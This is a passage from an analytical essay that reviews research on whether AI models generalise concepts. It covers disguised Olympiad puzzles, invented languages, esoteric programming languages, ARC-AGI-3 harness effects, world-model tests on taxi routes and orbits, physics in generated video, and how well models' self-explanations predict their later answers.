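Khouja and colleagues altered the spelling in 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. A typical problem gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and apply them to new phrases. The researchers wrote separate rules for swapping letters in each problem, so that knowing the real language no longer helped but the reasoning required stayed the same.

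Turkish shows why this takes care. The ending that means "without" is *-siz* when the last vowel before it is *e* or *i*, and *-suz* when that vowel is *o* or *u*. So *şeker* (sugar) becomes *şekersiz*, and *tuz* (salt) becomes *tuzsuz*. If *e* and *i* trade places with *o* and *u*, these words become *şokorsuz* and *tizsiz*. The vowels still go together in the same pairs, so a solver can find the rule in the same way. If only *e* and *o* trade places, *şekersiz* becomes *şokorsiz*, and the vowel in the ending sounds much less like the one before it. The puzzle would become much harder and perhaps impossible.

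The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but no model scored above 48% on the disguised ones. Unfamiliar spelling seems to make the problems slightly harder for people too. When Khouja and colleagues randomly gave 172 people either an original or a disguised problem, those given a disguised one scored 5.7% lower. That trial used only six fairly easy problems, so we can't tell from it how much of the models' drop has the same cause.

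A further experiment suggests that knowledge of the languages accounts for some of the drop. Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems, so reasoning alone could not give the answers. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. In one case it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. Memory of the puzzles themselves can't be the whole explanation, because scores also dropped on problems from 2025 that the competition had not yet published.

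The original score therefore mixes knowledge of a language with the ability to work out its rules, and the score on the disguised version is a better measure of that ability. *SynthWorlds* applies the same idea to factual knowledge. It uses two collections of documents with identical structure, one about the real world and one about an invented world where memorized facts don't help.

### Languages nobody has written

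A disguised problem still has an original that the model might recognise. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, avoided this by making up languages. They described each one in ordinary English, gave no example sentences, and asked models to write in it. Correct output in these languages goes against superficial patterns, such as which words usually occur together. People often use "stochastic parrot", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021, to mean that language models only reproduce such patterns.

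One group of tests used a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. A model might use these pairs more often just because they appear in the prompt, so the tests separated the effect of seeing the pairs from the effect of being told to use them. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that came from the list, across 50 attempts per model.

| Request | GPT-4o | OLMo | Qwen, with reasoning |
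|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary story, with no list in the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An ordinary story, with the rare pairs listed in the prompt | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| A story in a new language built from those pairs | 56.6% | 70.7% | 62.9% |

These figures are for output the researchers had cleaned up. Without cleaning, OLMo's last figure is 33%, still far above its figure for an ordinary story. But Llama, a base model not trained to follow instructions, didn't reliably use the pairs more often when told to than when it merely saw them.

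This is strong evidence that the other models responded to what the instruction meant. It may not be far transfer, though, because "use these" and "don't use these" are very common instructions, and only the letter pairs were unusual.

The translation tests are more demanding. In one, the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt, so a model can't get closer to it by copying. Some models still matched the answer key exactly. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, which appeared in unrelated contexts.

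Zimmerman and colleagues argue that an ability exists, so one clear success is enough. A model that correctly translates a sentence into a language nobody has used can do more than repeat familiar combinations of words. They don't claim that models understand as people do, and they accept that one could call the successes pattern matching if the patterns are abstract enough.

The argument provides little evidence about reliability. Several of the tests measure only whether the output moved in the right direction, for example whether it was closer to the answer key than a random string. That is enough to refute the claim that models only follow superficial patterns, but a translation can beat a random string and still be too inaccurate to use.

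### Programs in rare languages

Programming languages make transfer easier to score, because a computer can run the answer. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 programming problems in each of five languages that are deliberately awkward to use. They include Brainfuck and Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like a play. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, had only 2,028 projects tagged with Brainfuck and 11 with Shakespeare, compared with about 685,000 for the popular language Python.

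Brainfuck has eight single-character commands, which mostly move along a row of cells, each holding a number, and change those numbers by one. To add 2 and 3 in neighbouring cells, a program can use the loop `[->+<]`, which subtracts one from the first cell, moves right, adds one, moves back, and repeats until the first cell holds 0. The cells go from 2 and 3 to 1 and 4, and then to 0 and 5. Anyone who can add could follow this, but writing a sorting program this way requires keeping track of many cells.

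The strongest models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the rare languages, even though the prompts included each language's documentation. Adding three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with an earlier study of Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. The models in that study could rely on their knowledge of Python, so learning Pyth was nearer transfer.

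The results changed greatly when the models could use tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files, run their programs any number of times, and submit each solution up to three times. The study used four of the five languages. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, but Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3%.

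The best models often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing it by hand, and tested the results. The table shows how much this helped GPT-5.4.

| What GPT-5.4 could use | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| The documentation | 2 |
| The documentation and up to five rounds of feedback | 5 |
| Tools, but only for writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Tools, including Python programs that write Brainfuck | 79 |

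GPT-5.4 could sort numbers in Python, so the first row doesn't show that it fails to understand sorting. The last row doesn't show that it can write Brainfuck unaided, but it had to work out how the language behaves to build a program that writes it correctly. It turned most of the unfamiliar work into something familiar, which is a sensible way to use a concept one already has.

As with definitions, having a method in words did not guarantee that weaker models could use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without written advice based on the successful strategy. When it also received a small library of Python code for building Brainfuck programs, without any solutions, it solved 64. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 4 to only 7 with the same library.

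### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 also takes away the instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC benchmarks, released it in March 2026. Its turn-based games require players to find out what their actions do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games before release, and that people can solve all of them. Scores also depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people.

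The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations.

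OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much this matters. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each time. On the public games, it scored 13.3% under these conditions and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier play. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

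ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

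Which of Astra's scores matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, the higher score seems fairer. Preserving the model's reasoning gives it no new information about the game. Human players also remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the Standard harness adds a task demand that they didn't face. A reminder about a character's beliefs, like the one that helped Llama 3.1 in the theory-of-mind tests, is different because it points the model to the concept being tested.

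The relevant score is 62.7% if the claim is that Astra can also decide what to write down and manage with only its notes. ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. Anyone planning to use Astra in a product that discards its reasoning would also need to know the lower score. Anyone who claims that a system has a concept should therefore specify the range of problems, what the system can remember, and which tools it can use.

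Astra's efficiency is evidence that it wasn't succeeding by trying everything. With the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the typical person who completed them, and about half as many on average. It recorded where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next in notes written in a compact notation it had made up.

These results still don't isolate a particular concept, because the score combines the exploration, memory and planning needed to win a game. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges. Their format has been public since March, so developers could have trained later models on similar games even if the test games stayed private. A tester could learn more by changing one rule partway through a game and checking whether the model revises its notes and moves, as a person who understood the old rule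 would.

### Problems nobody had solved

If a problem is unsolved, no training text contains a correct solution to it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. The conjecture is that if a network of points joined by lines stays in one piece when any single line is removed, one can choose a set of loops so that every line is on exactly two of them. In a cube, the outlines of the six faces are such a set, because each edge belongs to two faces. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that its newer model has also helped solve long-standing problems.

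A correct new proof is much stronger evidence than a correct answer to a textbook question. The model can't have memorised the proof, and a shortcut is unlikely to produce a long argument in which every step holds. Mathematicians can check the steps without knowing how the model works. The proof may combine techniques that were already in the literature, but people's proofs usually do too. Such a proof is hard to explain unless the model could use the relevant concepts, at least in that case.

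A model's successes in new mathematics don't show how reliably it can use the concepts involved, because people hear mainly about the attempts that worked. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and its developers let it try 300 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The developers can check the attempts and publish the one that works. Someone who asks the model an everyday question usually gets one attempt and may not be able to check it. To judge reliability from new mathematics, one would need to know how many problems and attempts failed, and how much people helped.

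A benchmark score is better in this respect because it counts failures. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. The score suggests that Astra's success in mathematics is not limited to a few lucky proofs, but it doesn't show that Astra uses simpler concepts equally well elsewhere.

Difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for a model, so a model that solves a hard problem may still fail at an easier one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI credits with the proof, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's simple-looking games. The harness explains part of this low score, but even the model's improved score of 38.3% on the public games was below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

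A direct test would ask the same model simple questions about the concepts in its proof. For example, if a single line joins two cubes, no loop can include that line, because there is no other way back, so no set of loops can cover every line twice. Testers could ask about points and lines, or about round trips through two groups of islands joined by one bridge, where no trip crosses the same bridge twice. Asking a hundred such questions once each, along with versions that have a second bridge, would show how often the model uses the concept when nobody is selecting its best attempt.

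## Whether a model has learned the law behind its data

Developers rarely disclose everything a large language model was trained on, so some researchers train smaller models on data generated from a known rule, such as a street map or the law of gravity. They can then check whether a model's behaviour follows that rule or only appears to when tested on familiar cases. Othello-GPT, an early example, was trained only on lists of moves.

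### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to give directions in Manhattan. They represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of road, and took start and end points from real taxi rides. Each training example listed a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as "east, north, north", but included no map.

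One model learned from the shortest routes between pairs of points. A second learned from routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, as traffic might cause. The third learned from routes made of random turns.

On journeys that weren't in the training data, the models gave valid directions from start to finish 96 to 99% of the time. The first model found the shortest route in 97% of cases. Nearly all the models' individual turns were legal.

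Legal turns are weak evidence that the models had learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if the column has room left. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

### Two tests based on finite automata

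A finite automaton describes a system that is always in one of a limited number of states. For each state, it specifies which symbols can come next and which state each symbol leads to. In the taxi data, the state is the current intersection together with the destination, and the symbols are mostly compass directions.

A theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode implies that if the automaton has no redundant states, any two different states allow different sets of continuations. Two sequences that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations. These facts give two tests of whether a model has the map.

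- **Compression:** take two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** take two routes that end in different states, and find the continuations that are possible from only one of them. The model should allow these after one route and not after the other.

On a plain grid, "east, north" and "north, east" end at the same corner. A model that then allows "north, north" after the first route but not after the second makes a compression error. Suppose two other corners differ in how far the road runs north, three blocks from one and two from the other. Going north is legal at both, so testing single turns can't show whether a model distinguishes them. The test has to reach the third "north", which is legal only from the first corner.

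In the table, precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
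| Shortest, with random traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The true map, for comparison | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Compression is a strict test. A model fails on a pair of routes if it allows even a single continuation after one route but not after the other. A score of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean that nine tenths of the model's map is wrong.

### Impossible streets and forced detours

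To find out what map the models' directions implied, Vafa and colleagues had each model generate thousands of routes, then drew the streets those routes would need. Their program kept every intersection in its true place and added a false street only when a route didn't fit the real streets. The map from the model trained on random routes included streets that supposedly ran northwest but actually headed east, and others that would need flyovers.

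Occasional errors don't explain this map. When Vafa and colleagues introduced errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The researchers then sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one, forcing a detour. With a 1% chance of replacement at each turn, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the model trained on shortest routes, and from 96% to 52% for the one trained with random traffic. The first model's training routes averaged about 40 turns, so roughly a third of its journeys would include a detour (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). Its share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single forced turn usually made a route invalid.

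The model trained on random routes still reached the destination 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced with random ones, and 74% of the time when three quarters were. The map with the impossible streets came from this same model, so an incoherent map did not stop it from reaching the destination after most detours.

The model trained on random routes was probably better prepared for detours, because those routes already wandered. The other two models were trained only on efficient routes, so a forced turn put them in a situation their training data didn't cover. A driver with a map would plan a new route from there. By the working standard adopted earlier, these two models had the map only for routes without detours.

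### From orbits to forces

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted the planets' positions very well but didn't explain why they move that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. Under this law, the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

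In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn to use Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions. For new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Their main test, the inductive bias probe, examines how the model learns something new. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate from a few examples in one way rather than another. A physicist given a few measurements of a planet's orbit will extrapolate in terms of mass, position and velocity, and the probe tests whether the model does the same.

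1. Specify the state that should determine everything else. For an orbit, it consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make up 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples. In each example, the input is an orbit and the output is a number calculated from its state by a simple formula.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each task, which means training it a little further on those examples.
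4. Have every copy predict the outputs for the same set of new orbits.
5. Take pairs of these orbits and measure how similar the copies' predictions are for the two.
6. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.
7. Check whether the pairs that the oracle treats as similar are also the ones that the model treats as similar.

The probe doesn't score the predictions as right or wrong, because 100 examples leave many reasonable ways to extrapolate.

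In a simpler case, a walker starts on the first of five squares in a row and can step right, step left or stay put. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square. Vafa and colleagues gave each square a label of 0 or 1 at random and fine-tuned models on labelled walks. A model that keeps track of the walker's square should give both walks the same label.

They tried this with five types of network that had learned to predict legal steps perfectly. On a scale from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for perfect consistency, the transformer scored 0.48 and the best network scored 0.78. All five were more likely to confuse the three middle squares with one another, which allow the same next steps, than to confuse squares with different legal steps. The networks seem to have grouped squares partly by which steps could come next.

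The orbit model also did badly. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the orbit model to predict the force on a planet and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems, calling each sample a galaxy.

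| Sample | Formula that best matched the predicted force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law, for comparison | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas don't contain the distance, although doubling the distance should cut the force to a quarter. When the program searched the oracle's predictions instead, it found Newton's law all five times, so the search method works when the predictions follow a simple law.

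Vafa and colleagues say the model behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample, but it may have no law at all. If its predictions are just inaccurate, the program will still return the formula that best fits 1,000 of them, and a new sample will produce a new formula. The table is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but poor evidence that they follow the five laws it lists.

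The oracle also had an advantage because it received the masses directly. A planet's path around a much heavier star barely depends on the planet's own mass, so nobody could work out that mass from the orbit, yet the force is proportional to it. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. If the force is F₁ at distance r₁, Newton's law gives F₁ × (r₁/r)² at any other distance r, whatever the masses are.

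The unknown masses can't fully explain the model's errors. In a separate test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the masses dropped out, and the model's predictions were still poor. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The formula that matched its predictions was m₁ × exp(−r), which correctly gets weaker with distance but is still wrong.

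### Ellipses or forces

Planets in the original training data didn't pull on one another, so each followed an ellipse. Kepler's laws were enough to predict their positions, so training didn't reward the model for finding Newton's.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for training choices that would make a transformer learn Newton's account, and found three obstacles.

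The first was how the original model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own arbitrary code, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force that depends on them. Using fewer bins or plain numbers solves the problem.

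With plain numbers, small errors also built up from one prediction to the next until simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the model to recover from errors. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins.

Even then, the model fitted ellipses. The remaining obstacle was that it could see too much of the past. In Newton's account, a planet's next position depends only on where it is and how fast it is moving, which two recent positions are enough to estimate:

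next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Liu and colleagues therefore limited a model to two positions and compared it with one that saw 100. They used probes, which are simple models trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. The table shows how well the probes did, where 1 is perfect.

| Positions the model could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
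|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that simple design choices determine whether an AI system becomes a curve-fitter or a physicist, because the result for the force is almost guaranteed. As the equation shows, a model given only two positions must compute the acceleration to predict the next one accurately. Acceleration is proportional to force, so any such model that predicts well must contain some trace of the force.

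They also gave every star the same mass, whereas the original data included stars of different masses. Two positions give a planet's speed and direction but not how strongly its star pulls on it, so the two-position model would have needed at least a third position to predict the original orbits.

The model that saw 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately over many steps, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. So limiting the number of positions the model saw made the force easier to find inside it but made its predictions worse. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would do better in unfamiliar situations. A sudden push halfway through an orbit would be a good test, since the ellipse fitted to the earlier positions would no longer apply.

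### Having a law without using it

In the two planetary studies, Vafa and colleagues tested what a model did after fine-tuning, while Liu and colleagues looked for information inside it. A model could have learned the law and still fail the inductive bias probe, because fine-tuning on a few examples might adjust some other part of the network and leave the law unused.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The models never saw coordinates, but a model trained on seven types of question formed an internal map of the world that Park could read with probes.

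Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and taught them to the model through fine-tuning. When the new examples were about angles, the model could also answer other types of question about the new cities, but when they were about distances, it could answer only distance questions. When the examples mixed distance questions with another type, the model generally put the new cities in the wrong place on its internal map, with errors nearly ten times as large as those from mixtures without distance questions. Another model, trained on the same cities from the start, placed them as accurately as any others.

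Failing after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model lacked the law beforehand. But models that have learned a law do seem better able to build on it. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes and found that the more accurately probes could read the state of the cube from a model, the more the model improved with further training.

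Running the inductive bias probe on a model that had learned the law would make the objection easier to assess. The oracle isn't a substitute because it receives the state directly instead of having to find it inside a trained network. Liu and colleagues' two-position model would be a reasonable candidate, but they did not run the probe on it. If that model also failed, fine-tuning would explain the original failure better than a missing law would.

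The objection is serious for someone who wants to know what a network contains. It matters less to someone who plans to fine-tune an orbit model to calculate forces, because the forces will be bad whether or not the objection is correct.

### From small models to large ones

Vafa and colleagues call their orbit predictor a foundation model, a term that usually means a large model trained on broad data and suited to many uses. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to this label. The orbit model had to discover gravity from positions alone, as Newton's contemporaries did, whereas a large language model has been trained on many textbooks that state Newton's law and give worked examples. The orbit model's failure is therefore little evidence that a large language model lacks the law.

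More varied training may also help. Park found that models trained on two or three types of question developed more similar internal maps than models trained on one, even when the models had no question type in common. The taxi model trained on the most varied routes also handled detours best. Findings about a network trained on one narrow task may therefore not hold for a network trained on thousands.

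Both teams led by Vafa also tested general models. The taxi study included puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same single arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so the same further statements are possible after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one solution, but scored only 0.21 for compression. The best of the eight models, a version of Qwen 1.5, scored 0.53. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

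In the planetary study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received 450 positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, along with the force at ten of those positions. The models weren't told that these numbers were forces. One way to find the missing numbers is to multiply each known number by the planet's squared distance from the sun. This product is the same at every position, so dividing it by the squared distance at another position gives the number there.

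Most of the models' predictions were poor. These models could surely state Newton's law if asked, so they probably failed either to recognise that it applied or to carry out the calculation. The task also required them to write out hundreds of numbers, which is a separate demand from knowing the law. The test used only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about large models in general. The disguised planning tasks described earlier are better evidence. In those tasks, the newest models usually applied unfamiliar rules correctly once the prompt stated them.

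A better test for large models would be an answer-changing variant with an invented law. For example, if the force fell with the cube of the distance, a model that applied Newton's law from memory would get the wrong numbers.

### Physical laws in generated video

Video generators produce videos from a text prompt or a starting picture. If a generator has learned physical laws, objects in its videos should fall, swing and collide correctly even in unfamiliar scenes. The same picture can have many plausible continuations, so comparing the output with a single real recording would be unfair.

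In *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, Tragoudaras, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked whether generated videos obeyed conservation laws, such as the conservation of energy. They started from 130 recordings of real objects and found that the models often broke these laws in videos that looked good. *Phantom* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which models seem to handle unfamiliar scenes by imitating particular training examples rather than applying a general rule.

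*Apple-π* (2026) reports that models generally do worse when a scene involves several laws than when it involves one. If a ball falls and then hits another ball, its speed at the end of the fall has to be its speed at the start of the collision, and the models have trouble carrying such information forward. Some drop would be expected anyway, since a model has more chances to make a mistake with several laws. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the laws were the same.

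A low score may therefore have little to do with whether the model learned the law. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) separates three abilities: reproducing a law, working out an object's state from a picture, and carrying that state forward in time. The paper adapts six video models to show a hanging object during an earthquake. The training objective included no physics, but the models still learned a law of motion well enough to follow it in new cases. They even learned a part of the law that accounted for only 0.74% of the object's squared displacement in the training videos.

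The same models failed to make the object swing properly when given only a single frame. One frame shows where a hanging object is but not its speed or direction, so knowing the law of motion is not enough to predict how it will move next.

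## Explanations as evidence

A language model, unlike an orbit predictor or a video generator, can be asked why it gave an answer. A good explanation doesn't establish that the model has the concept, because the model writes explanations the same way it writes any other text, and its training data contains many good ones to imitate. In Akimitsu's economics exam, the models gave complete arguments for most of their wrong answers.

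### Four properties of an explanation

A correct explanation gives true reasons that support the answer. A plausible one convinces its readers. A consistent one fits the model's answers to other questions, and a faithful one reflects what produced the answer.

Suppose a model answers the usual Monty Hall problem with the shortcut "three doors and a goat, so swap". If the host instead slips and opens a door by accident, the model's answer could be right or wrong, because it may use a different mechanism. Each explanation below has only one of the four properties.

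| Explanation for "swap" in the usual puzzle | Model's answer when the host slips | The property it has |
|---|---|---|
| The host had to avoid the car, so the door he left closed is more likely to hide it | Swap | Correct |
| The first pick is wrong two times in three, and opening a door can't change that | It makes no difference | Plausible |
| Changing your mind brings luck | Swap | Consistent |
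| There are three doors and a goat | It makes no difference | Faithful |

The first explanation is right, but people who feel sure that two closed doors mean even odds won't believe it. It also implies that a host who opens a door by accident is a different case, but the model treats both cases the same. The second convinces many people but is false, because seeing a goat behind an accidentally opened door raises the chance that the first pick was right from 1/3 to 1/2. The third is nonsense, but anyone who took it literally would predict both of the model's answers. The fourth gives the real cause of the model's first answer, but it is no reason to switch doors and it wrongly predicts the second answer.

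Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to check from outside, because nobody can determine the true cause from the text. Consistency is much easier to check.

### Predicting the model's next answer

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measures how well a model's explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to related questions, which the paper calls counterfactual simulatability.

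1. Ask the model a question and have it explain its answer. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich (a BLT) in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork.
2. Write related questions, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
3. Have a reader predict the model's answers from the explanation. Here the prediction is "yes". Discard any question for which the explanation implies no answer.
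4. Put the related questions to the model and compare. GPT-4 answered "no" about the pork belly.

The score is called precision:

precision = number of correct predictions ÷ number of related questions for which the explanation implies an answer

Precision doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true. A model might answer that eagles can fly because all birds can, then answer that penguins can fly too. Its explanation would be false but would correctly predict the second answer.

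On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged about 80% precision, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than an explanation written afterwards. Precision barely correlated with plausibility (about 0.02, compared with about 0.38 between different people's plausibility ratings). Chen and colleagues therefore warn that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more informative.

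Both models are now old, and 80% is hard to interpret in any case. A reader could predict many of the answers without any explanation, by working out the right answer and assuming the model would give it.

### How much the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, dealt with this by having predictors guess each answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. They report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

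gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A predictor who goes from 70% to 80% has a gain of 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 33%.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the questions described a real person from a public dataset and asked for a choice between two answers, such as whether or not a patient has heart disease. The related question described a similar case that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age. There were 7,000 such pairs. Five language models, including some of the 18, made the predictions.

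Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. In plain accuracy, that is an improvement of 4 to 11 percentage points.

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. Across five families of models, a model's own explanations produced average gains of 30 to 36%, compared with 28 to 33% for the replacements. The model's own explanations produced larger gains in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack.

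That conclusion seems reasonable, but only about a tenth of the gain supports it. The rest remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first one's workings. The two models may have weighed the same details, or the predictors may have learned mainly what a sensible judge would consider. Either way, that larger part of the gain shows that explanations are useful for prediction without showing that the first model has self-knowledge.

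Some explanations were badly misleading. In roughly 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to let a vehicle kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the vehicle go straight on, explaining that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. Under that principle, swapping the men and women was an answer-preserving variant, but after the swap GPT-5.2 made the vehicle swerve.

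Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Random variation explains only part of the general shortfall. For one Qwen model, knowing its most likely answer to every question would have given a gain of 78%, while its explanations gave 36%.

### Why the choice of questions matters

People seem to benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, took yes-or-no questions from the same source as Chen and colleagues and produced seven sets of related questions. Language models wrote three of the sets. The other four were made by applying rules to the original questions, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" Hong and Roth then asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers, first without its explanations and then with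 them.

| Source of the related question | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| "All", "most" or "some" exchanged | 82% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth count the result in favour of explanations, but a large rise in confidence with almost no rise in accuracy looks more like a warning about them.

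The language models that made the same kind of prediction improved far more than people did, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which needed less help. Their predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human readers almost as well as the readers agreed with one another, but those readers had the narrower task of deciding what an explanation implied. A gain measured with language models as readers, as in Mayne and colleagues' study, may therefore not hold for people.

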